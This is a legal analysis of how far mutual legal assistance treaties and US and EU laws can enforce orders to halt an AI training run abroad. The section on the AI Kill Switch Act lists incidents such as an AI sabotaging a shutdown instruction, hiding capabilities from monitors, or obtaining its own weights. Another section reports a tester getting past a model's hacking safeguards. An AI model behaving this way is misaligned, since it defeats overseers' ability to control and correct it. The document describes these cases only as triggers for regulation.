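# Limits of Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties for Enforcing Administrative AI Stop Orders

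## What a stop order is and how a legal assistance treaty works

A stop order is a government agency's order that a developer halt the training or operation of an AI system. A mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) obliges the states that join it to help each other gather evidence, and take related measures such as freezing property, in criminal matters. Regulators issue stop orders under administrative law, while prosecutors use MLATs to trace drug money or obtain bank records from abroad. An AI developer can have its head office in one country, its engineers in another and its chips in a third, but the agency can send officers to only one of those countries. MLATs are among the few standing arrangements under which one state uses its own warrants and court orders for another's benefit, so a regulator has an obvious reason to consider them.

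Suppose a US agency orders a US developer to halt a training run that has 100 days left. The chips are in a partner country that is friendly to the United States and has an MLAT with it. A local subsidiary operates the chips. The developer owns the subsidiary, but it is incorporated under the partner country's law and its staff live there. The subsidiary continues the run.

### Making rules and enforcing them

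International law treats making a rule about foreign conduct very differently from enforcing that rule abroad. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law, separates three kinds of state authority, or jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes jurisdiction to prescribe as the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct; jurisdiction to adjudicate as the authority to apply that law, chiefly through courts and administrative tribunals; and jurisdiction to enforce as the authority to use power to compel compliance.

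A state has fairly wide freedom to make rules that apply to conduct abroad. According to Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), it needs a sufficient connection with the foreign event, and nationality is the best established connection, for companies as well as people. That covers the US developer in the example. The subsidiary is a harder case because it is a company of the partner country. The agency would probably argue that the training run has substantial effects in the United States or threatens essential US interests such as national security. Governments do rely on both arguments, but Kamminga notes that both are unsettled. States use the effects principle mostly in commercial cases and have never agreed on its precise content, and the conditions for invoking essential interests are ill-defined. The agency's claim to bind the subsidiary directly is therefore only arguable.

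The United States has pressed claims of this sort before. In 1982 it declared an embargo on non-US firms' sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to penalise non-US firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated. Other governments protested and turned to blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with a foreign state's measures or forbid courts to recognise its judgments. The United States eventually suspended enforcement in both cases. If the partner country had a blocking statute that covered the stop order, the subsidiary would break local law by obeying the order.

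The law on enforcement is much less open to dispute. The leading authority is still the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice considered whether Turkey could try a Frenchman over a collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas. The court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Kamminga calls this rule uncontroversial and says that enforcement without the host state's consent is absolutely unlawful.

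In the example, US officers may not enter the data centre to cut the power or remove the chips. Much milder acts can also be illegal. Swiss law makes it a crime to act on behalf of a foreign government on Swiss territory, and the Swiss authorities have applied this even to taking depositions, the sworn statements that lawyers collect before a trial. In one case they arrested the person responsible, then released that person and kept the transcripts.

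The agency can still use its powers at home against the parent company in the United States, and a parent can usually tell its subsidiary what to do. US courts used this kind of leverage in the 1980s, when they allowed heavy fines on banks with American branches that failed to hand over records held abroad. Where such pressure works, a treaty is unnecessary. The treaty matters if the parent would rather pay fines than stop, has little left to lose in the United States, or has lost control of the people running the chips. The agency also can't simply ask a judge in the partner country to enforce its order, since courts commonly refuse to enforce another state's penal, tax or other public law. This makes a treaty that obliges the partner country to help look more attractive.

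### Four kinds of legal command

A company that keeps training an AI model after an agency has told it to stop can be acting illegally in several senses, because four kinds of legal command could apply to the same training run. They differ in who issues them and what happens to a company that disobeys.

| Legal command | Who issues it | What disobedience leads to | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative order | An agency, using powers from a statute | Whatever the statute provides, often a civil penalty or a court case | An agency orders a developer to halt a training run |
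| Civil penalty | An agency or a court | Debt collection, without a criminal conviction | A developer owes $1 million for each day it trains past the deadline |
| Injunction | A court, usually at the agency's request | Punishment for contempt of court, by fines or even jail | A judge orders the developer to shut the run down by Friday |
| Criminal offence | A legislature defines it, and a prosecutor brings the charge | Conviction, with a fine or prison | A statute makes it a crime to continue training knowingly after a stop order |

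An AI law may let an agency order a halt and back the order with civil penalties without making defiance a crime. Within one country, whether defiance is a crime may mostly affect how severely the state can punish it. When the state seeks help from another country, the distinction determines which office handles the request and under what rules. The UK Home Office's *Request for Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), a guide for foreign authorities, directs civil requests to different officials from those who handle criminal ones. These officials work under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, a 1975 statute on evidence for foreign proceedings and the Hague Conventions on civil matters.

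An injunction begins as a civil order, but a judge can jail a person who defies it. An injunction against a training run may therefore have a criminal aspect even though no legislature has made the training itself a crime.

### From letters rogatory to treaties

Before MLATs, a prosecutor who needed to compel evidence from abroad relied on letters rogatory. In a letter rogatory, a judge in one country asks a judge in another to perform an act, such as ordering a witness to testify or issuing a search warrant. The request goes through diplomatic channels, and the foreign court grants it as a courtesy.

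Knapp (1988), in *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties as a Way to Pierce Bank Secrecy*, called the letters rogatory procedure "terribly burdensome". Knapp was a US Justice Department official who had led the American side in treaty talks with the Bahamas and Thailand, and so had an interest in favouring treaties, but the complaints are specific. Letters rogatory took months or years, and their drafters had to satisfy foreign formalities and explain American offences to lawyers who had never heard of them. Help might be unavailable for offences that are wrong only because a statute forbids them, such as breaches of tax or currency rules. A crime of defying an AI regulator would be another such offence. Many foreign courts would assist only a "judicial proceeding", and did not count the work of a grand jury, the American panel that decides whether to indict. Letters rogatory also generally could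 not overcome bank secrecy.

The last two defects became serious as the drug trade grew. Traffickers moved their money through banks in secrecy jurisdictions, and investigators had to trace it to find out who ran the business. They needed the bank records to obtain an indictment, but many foreign courts would not help until an indictment had been issued.

The first American MLAT, with Switzerland, came into force in 1977. Knapp describes the case of Stanley Rifkin, whom a Los Angeles grand jury indicted in 1978 for using a bank's transfer code to wire $10 million to a Swiss account. Shortly before the trial, the judge excluded Rifkin's statements and the diamonds he had bought with the money. Prosecutors could still use the treaty to get authenticated Swiss bank records and Swiss depositions to support them. Rifkin pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years. In the treaty's first six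 years, the United States made 202 requests and Switzerland made 65. A Justice Department study credited the evidence with contributing to about 145 convictions.

Some foreign governments signed because they had drug problems of their own, and some because they wanted evidence from the United States in return. Knapp reports that the American fines on banks were also widely seen as a major impetus for talks with Britain, Canada, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, whose governments preferred an agreed procedure to subpoenas served on their banks' American branches. A state's ability to act alone at home can therefore help bring about a treaty, which is relevant to how a government might win cooperation on AI.

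The main difference between an MLAT and a letter rogatory is that an MLAT is binding. A state that receives a proper request must help unless the treaty gives it a reason to refuse. Requests also bypass the embassies. Each state names a central authority, usually an office in its justice or interior ministry, and these offices write to each other directly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Treaty Requests*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors, describes the treaty route as generally faster and more reliable. The United States had only four MLATs in force in October 1988. It now has a broad network of them and has also joined multilateral conventions with assistance provisions, including UN conventions against organised crime and corruption. Where no treaty applies, the Justice Department may still act on a letter rogatory as a matter of comity (courtesy between states) and reciprocity.

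The rule against enforcement on foreign soil still applies. Hazim, in *Identifying and Understanding Mutual Legal Assistance Obligations Under International Law*, contrasts older attempts by states to extend their own jurisdiction across borders with the treaty method, in which one state asks another to exercise its domestic powers. Local police, for example, carry out a search under a local warrant. The requesting state can therefore obtain only actions that the other state's law allows its own officials to take.

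### The path of a request

In an ordinary mutual legal assistance case, a US prosecutor investigating a fraud might need records from a company in England that will not hand them over voluntarily.

The investigators would normally start with a phone call. The Council of Europe's *Mutual Legal Assistance Manual* (2013) advises prosecutors to begin any complex matter informally, police to police or prosecutor to prosecutor, even when they know a formal request will follow. These contacts can settle simple points, such as the company's exact name and address, and let the other side explain what the formal request must contain. Sometimes they produce all the evidence needed. A formal request becomes necessary when compulsion is required, for instance to search premises, question an unwilling witness, or obtain bank records or the contents of emails.

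The prosecutor then asks the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs for a model request suited to the treaty, since treaties differ slightly. This office is the American central authority, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and it handles both incoming and outgoing requests. The prosecutor drafts the request, the office finalises it or returns it for changes, and a Department official signs it. No American judge has to take part. If the other country works in another language, the office generally waits for a translation before sending the request.

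The request goes directly to the foreign central authority. For most criminal matters in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, this is a unit of the Home Office. The tax authority handles tax cases, and Scotland has its own central authority. The Home Office unit checks the request and may return it if information is missing. If it accepts the request, it arranges for a British authority to carry it out, and that authority applies to a local court if the measure requires a warrant or court order.

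British law governs this stage. The Council of Europe stresses that a requested state follows its domestic law on whether and how it can help. Depending on the country, the people affected may be able to challenge the request in court, as holders of Swiss bank accounts often did in the early years of the Swiss treaty. British officials normally neither confirm nor deny that a request exists. If domestic law requires them to disclose it in order to carry it out, they will usually give the foreign authority a chance to withdraw it first.

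Once the British authorities have the records, they send them to the United States, where the prosecutor can use them for the purpose stated in the request. Using them in a different case or sharing them with a third country requires a new written application to the UK Home Office or other responsible British central authority. Treaties typically also cover returning the evidence after the case ends.

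### What a state can ask for

Early MLATs were mainly about documents, and bank and company records are still typical requests. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* picks out four powers in the American treaties: to summon witnesses, compel the production of documents and other evidence, issue search warrants and serve legal papers. Taken together with the lists in Knapp and in the British guide, the usual forms of assistance are:

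- producing bank, company, court and communications records;
- taking statements and sworn testimony, including by video link;
- searching premises and seizing evidence;
- serving subpoenas and other court documents;
- monitoring bank accounts and intercepting communications, in some countries;
- moving a prisoner temporarily to another country to testify;
- freezing property under a restraint order, which keeps it available for later confiscation;
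- confiscating the proceeds of crime, and instrumentalities, meaning property that someone used or meant to use to commit a crime.

Some treaties add a catch-all clause for any other help that the requested state's law does not forbid. They do not cover arrest, so a state that wants a fugitive handed over has to use extradition, which runs under separate treaties. The sources differ on finding people. Knapp says a treaty typically covers it, while the Council of Europe would usually leave the search for suspects to informal police channels.

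The items about property are the most relevant to an AI regulator, because a training run depends on a large amount of expensive property. The other items would mostly help the regulator prove that the run had continued.

### The tests ahead

A request from the United States must pass several tests before the partner country takes any action against the subsidiary. The matter must be criminal, which the Council of Europe interprets strictly to mean an investigation or proceedings against the perpetrators of an offence under ordinary criminal law. The conduct may also have to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality), though treaties vary in whether and how strictly they require this. The requested measure must be available under both the treaty and the partner country's law. The partner country must have no ground for refusal, such as a rule against helping with political offences.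 The help must also arrive before the training run ends, which in this case means within 100 days.

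## Which AI stop orders carry criminal penalties

Whether defying a stop order is a crime depends on the statute behind the order. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that lets an agency halt an AI training run. Several bills would create that power or a similar one, and the bill that deals most directly with emergency shutdowns relies on civil penalties. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an older export law to force two of the most capable AI models offline. Wilful violation of that law is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

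### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. The bill would require large AI developers to maintain the technical means to shut down their models. It would also allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to order a shutdown in an emergency.

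The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered AI system;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
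- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing such as red-teaming, where testers attack a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws.

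After an incident, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, such as stopping inference (running the model to produce answers), cutting off users, suspending particular accounts or shutting the system down. The company must preserve the weights and the system's operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The agency must then verify that it has done so by audit, inspection or other technical review.

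A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This timetable suits a regulator facing a training run with 100 days left, because the company can't keep training while it appeals to the Secretary. A court could presumably suspend the order if the company persuaded it to.

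The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other breaches of the bill. Over the 100 days left in the example, the total could reach $2 billion. That would ruin a company near the bill's lower revenue limit of $500 million a year, but a developer worth hundreds of billions might decide to pay it. The Secretary must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a penalty, so payment might not be due until after the run had finished.

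The Secretary can also refer an actual or anticipated violation to the Attorney General, who may then bring a civil action in a federal district court for "appropriate relief". The obvious relief would be an injunction, backed by the threat of jail for contempt.

The bill creates no new criminal offence. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to the government about a material fact, so an executive could be prosecuted for falsely confirming that a model was off, but not for openly refusing to turn it off, at least until a court intervened.

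### Whether the bill reaches a model in training

The model in the example is unfinished and has no outside users. The bill never mentions training, so whether the Secretary could halt the training run depends on the bill's definitions.

The developer would probably be a "covered entity", which means a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. An established developer would qualify through the models it already sells, and the definition of an incident is not limited to those models. The bill would not cover a laboratory that had never released a product, however capable the model it was training.

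The model is less certain to be a "covered technology", which means an AI system "developed" with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. Early in a training run, the developer may not have used that much. Later, its lawyers could still argue that a partly trained model has not yet been "developed".

The need for an incident is a bigger obstacle. The Secretary could act if a model hid a capability from its monitors or obtained its own weights during ordinary training. But the evidence that an unfinished model is dangerous will often come from structured testing, which the bill excludes. Fears about what the model will be able to do once training ends don't count as incidents either. The bill therefore gives the Secretary little power to halt a training run as a precaution.

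If the American parent lawfully told its subsidiary to shut the model down and the subsidiary refused, the refusal might count as one kind of incident, interference with a shutdown instruction. The Secretary would then have to show that "shutting down" a system includes ending its training. The bill's list of possible measures is open-ended, which helps the Secretary's case, but the measures it names mostly concern a model already in use.

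The Secretary could fix some of this by rule. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The factors to weigh include the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, so a rule could cover unreleased models and laboratories without revenue. The bill does not give the Secretary the same power over the definition of an incident.

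The bill gives the Secretary little direct power abroad. The Secretary may investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", so the partner country's rules on foreign officials still apply. An order binds the covered entity, which in the example is the American parent, because the subsidiary runs the chips but offers no model to the public. The Secretary could fine the parent for failing to make its subsidiary stop. If the subsidiary's staff ignored both the parent and the Secretary, they would commit no crime under the bill, so a US prosecutor could not cite one in a treaty request.

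### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The US government has already forced a leading developer to withdraw its models, using a law that Congress did not write with AI models in mind. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had held back a powerful model called Mythos from wide release because the model was good at hacking. On 9 June 2026 the company released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

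News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreigners in the United States, because American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access too.

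The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company withdrew both models for everyone worldwide within hours.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that the result could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow weakness, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story.

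The instrument was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. It takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment required for a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, usually to control dealings with particular buyers. No known earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

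### Whether access to a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

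Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that one occurs when a person abroad types a question to a model. The weights stay on the company's servers and the user sees only the answer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence is also tied to named countries, so it cannot easily support a ban that covers Canadians and Danes.

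The department could reply that access may amount to a slow release of the technology, because rivals can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The deemed export rule leaves out compiled software even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to count as a release in the past. Rozenshtein suggests the department could instead argue that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. But the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

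These objections are much weaker in the foreign data centre example. To train a model there, the developer must put its training code and the weights on machines in the partner country. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, because they are the technology itself. The department would have a fairly strong legal basis for requiring a licence for that transfer before the run began.

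A licence requirement imposed mid-run would do less, because the code and the early weights are already abroad, and continuing to compute with them is not obviously an export, a re-export or a transfer. The letter to Anthropic restricted who could receive or use its models, but it did not order the company to stop training, and American staff could have carried on. In the example, a similar letter could forbid the parent from sending new code, letting foreign engineers work with controlled technology, or passing the finished model to another company. That might cripple the run, but the subsidiary could keep the chips running without breaking the licence rule. There would also be a dispute over whether US export law covers weights that a foreign company has produced abroad.

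### Withdrawal and the lawsuit

The restrictions lasted 18 days. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on future releases, according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

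By then the government was facing a lawsuit. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plaintiff as an American legal technology company with developers in Canada. The company sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers, and asked the court to set the directive aside. The withdrawal a week later allowed the government to argue that the case was moot because no directive remained to set aside. American courts do not always accept this argument when a defendant has stopped voluntarily and could start again. If the court dismissed the case as moot, the department's theory of exports would remain untested, and the department could use it again.

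### The criminal penalty behind the letter

Lutnick warned Anthropic that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn. The threat had a basis in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4819*, under which a person who wilfully breaks the export control law faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. The section covers attempts, conspiracies, and aiding and abetting, so it could apply to an engineer who knowingly helped send a model abroad as well as to the executive who decided to do it.

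"Wilfully" generally means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors often struggle to prove this in export cases because the rules are long and technical. A letter from the Commerce Secretary to the company's chief executive, naming the two models, would make that knowledge much easier to prove. The prosecution would still fail if a court decided that the conduct was not an export, which Anthropic did not test.

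The June letter is thus the closest existing equivalent to an AI stop order with a criminal penalty. Its weakness as the basis for a treaty request is that the crime is an unlicensed export. US prosecutors would have to show the partner country that a transfer broke the licence rule, and evidence that training had continued would not be enough. The dual criminality test raises the further question of whether the partner country treats unlicensed exports to its own territory as a crime.

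### A bill that would make training a crime

A bill now before Congress would go much further by banning anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

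The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover AI trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above about this level of computing. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release.

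Violating or circumventing the ban or the pause could bring up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be dissolved, which they call the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the bill would bar employees from the industry for ten years and give the department complete access to developers' data centres.

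If this bill became law, a training run above the threshold would be illegal from the first day of the pause. Prosecutors would have to prove that the run took place and how large it was, but not that the company had received a stop order. This is a simpler case to put to a foreign authority than the export offence, because the crime is the training itself. The penalties after the pause are less clear. Wilkins describes penalties for failing to comply with a charter, with 20 years for the worst offenders, while Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says only that the sentence could apply "in some cases". Whether a developer that held a charter and ignored a stop order could face prison would depend on how the offence was worded.

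The bill's effect on a run abroad is also uncertain. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Executives who directed a foreign run from California could well be covered by the offence, but the subsidiary's local engineers would have a good argument that they were not. The sponsors themselves look to international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

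Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its prospects improved in November, when the Democrats won the midterm elections. Wilkins reported that it was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it. President Donald Trump has resisted calls for stronger oversight and could veto it. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Lieu, Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce their bills, and could change the penalties.

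### Powers over the release of a model

Other measures apply when a model reaches the public. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

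These fines can exceed any fine in the American export statute. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. But they are administrative, and the Commission cannot seek a prison sentence for anyone who ignores a recall.

The AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, so an American developer cannot escape it by training abroad. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. The Commission could keep the finished model in the example from European customers, but it would have great difficulty using Article 93 to halt the training.

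US senators have been negotiating a comparable power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September 2026 Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and the report mentions no penalty for releasing a blocked model.

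Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that under this bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Going to court first would delay the government, but the block would presumably be a court order, so a company that defied it would immediately risk punishment for contempt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could get a court order only after issuing its own order, seeing the company defy it or prepare to, and suing.

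### The powers compared

In the example, only the Sanders and Casar bill would clearly make the training itself a crime, and its reach over the subsidiary's staff is doubtful.

| Power and status in December 2026 | Who may act | What it can halt | Reach abroad | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: bill introduced in July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Operation and access after an incident; training only on a broad reading | Binds the covered company, usually the parent; investigations abroad must respect applicable law | Civil: up to $20 million a day, and a possible injunction |
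| Export control letter: law in force; June 2026 controls withdrawn | Commerce Department | Exports, transfers and, if the department's theory is right, remote access; not training as such | Follows controlled items abroad; coverage of weights made abroad is open to dispute | Criminal if wilful: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison; also civil penalties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: bill introduced in September 2026 | The statute imposes the ban and the pause; a new department would issue charters | Training and deployment | Uncertain for foreign staff; sponsors rely on agreements and export controls | Criminal: up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |
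| EU AI Act: adopted in 2024 | European Commission | Availability on the EU market; not training before release | Applies to foreign companies that place models on the EU market | Administrative: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Senate draft: under negotiation in September 2026 | Federal government | Release | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's bill: leaked in October 2026 | A court, at the government's request | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Not reported | Presumably contempt of court |

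## When a regulator may use a treaty made for criminal cases

MLATs are for criminal matters, but financial regulators often discover a fraud before prosecutors do, and they may need foreign bank records to decide whether to refer the case to a prosecutor. Some treaties therefore let an administrative agency ask for help if its investigation could lead to criminal charges. An agency trying to enforce an AI stop order would want to use the same provision.

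The most detailed rule of this kind is Article 8 of the mutual legal assistance agreement between the European Union and the United States. It would apply to the training run in the example if the partner country were an EU member.

### Article 8 of the EU–US agreement

The European Union and the United States signed the agreement in June 2003, and it came into force on 1 February 2010, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Mutual Legal Assistance*. It adds to the treaties most EU countries already had with the United States and gave the remaining countries a partial treaty for the first time. Some of the older treaties, including those with France, Austria and Sweden, already provided for help to regulators. Article 8 of the agreement extended that help to every member state.

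The *Agreement on mutual legal assistance* (2003), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows a national administrative authority to obtain assistance when it is investigating conduct "with a view to a criminal prosecution of the conduct" or to referring it to criminal investigators or prosecutors. The authority must have a specific legal power to carry out the investigation. It cannot get assistance if it expects that no prosecution or referral will follow.

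An explanatory note, which forms part of the agreement, tightens these terms. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Agreements between the European Union and the United States of America* (2003), the Council suspended the talks in February 2003 because some delegations had concerns about specific points. It authorised its negotiators to agree notes on Article 8 and three other articles of this agreement and a parallel one on extradition.

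With the note included, an American agency must meet four conditions before an EU country owes it any help:

- it has the power to investigate crimes or to refer cases for criminal prosecution;
- American law makes the conduct under investigation subject to criminal punishment or criminal referral;
- the agency is contemplating a prosecution or referral when it makes the request;
- it is a federal agency.

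The Council of the European Union's *Handbook on the practical application of the EU-U.S. Mutual Legal Assistance* (2011) lists four American agencies with the necessary powers: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Internal Revenue Service. The handbook is a non-binding draft that EU and American officials wrote together. The SEC cannot bring criminal charges itself, but a wilful breach of the securities laws is a crime, and the SEC can pass its evidence to the Justice Department. An inquiry into a suspicious trade could therefore end in a civil penalty, a prosecution or both. Many banking supervisors in Europe have similar powers.

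The timing condition is less clear. Article 8 alone seems to allow a request from an agency that is undecided about a referral, since the article excludes agencies that expect none to follow. The note is stricter, because it requires the agency to be contemplating a criminal case on the day it asks. The agency doesn't need to have decided on one, though, and it may pursue civil penalties at the same time. A foreign official cannot easily check what an agency's staff are contemplating. The Justice Department provides some check, because Article 8 requests normally go through the central authorities. It depends on the same foreign offices for its own cases, so it has a reason to turn away a request that looks like a pretext.

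### State regulators

An EU country may help a regulator below the national level but has no duty to. The Council of the European Union gives the example of a state insurance regulator that can refer cases for prosecution, and says the distinction balances the serious crimes that federal agencies investigate against matters that "do not rise to national importance". The number of regulators probably mattered too. The United States has 50 states, each with many agencies, and the negotiators were worried enough about the number of requests to require consultations if those from regulators became an extraordinary burden.

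This could matter for AI because American states have passed their own AI laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies on civil penalties, which the state's attorney general can seek in court. If California created an agency with power to stop training runs and made it a crime to defy its orders, the agency would still depend on the partner country's willingness to help. But a California prosecutor with a criminal case could send an ordinary MLAT request through the Justice Department.

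### How Article 8 has worked

EU and American officials reviewed the agreement after five years. According to the Council of the European Union's *Review of the 2010 EU-US MLA Agreement* (2016), authorities had used Article 8 successfully and had reported no significant problems. The review does not give the number of requests from regulators, so it is weak evidence of how well the article would work in a large or contested case. The United States opened slightly over 2,000 files on outgoing requests of all kinds to EU countries between 2010 and 2014.

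European authorities seldom refused American requests. When they did, one reason was that the Americans had not shown a link between the evidence they wanted and the alleged crime. A regulator that mainly wanted a civil penalty and had only a weak theory of the crime would be especially likely to have this problem.

### An order backed only by civil penalties

Defying a shutdown order would not be a crime under the AI Kill Switch Act. If the bill became law and the Secretary of Homeland Security validly ordered the American parent to stop the run, the department might then ask the partner country for the data centre's records to prove that the chips were still working. The partner country would have no duty under Article 8 to provide them, because the explanatory note excludes matters in which the conduct "is not subject to criminal sanction or referral" under the requesting state's law.

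Ignoring the order would not be a crime, so the conduct would not qualify under the treaty. The department's lawyers might reply that its other branches, such as the Secret Service, investigate many crimes, but that would only help show that the agency has the necessary powers.

The partner country would have good grounds to reject a subtler argument based on the bill's referral clause. The clause lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who is in charge of federal prosecutors, and Article 8 mentions referral to "criminal investigation or prosecution authorities". Read very literally, Article 8 would cover the Secretary's referral. But the bill permits the referral only so that the Attorney General can bring a civil action, whereas the Council of the European Union describes the necessary power as one to refer a matter in order to launch a criminal proceeding.

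A regulator's ability to use Article 8 does not depend on the size of the penalty. The bill's huge daily fines do not allow it, but even a minor export violation could, if it was wilful. The Commerce Department is therefore in a stronger position than Homeland Security would be under the bill. Commerce's export enforcement agents investigate offences that carry prison sentences and take cases to federal prosecutors. If they suspected that someone had sent model weights to the partner country without a required licence, they could use Article 8 to ask for records of the transfer, but not to investigate training that broke no export rule.

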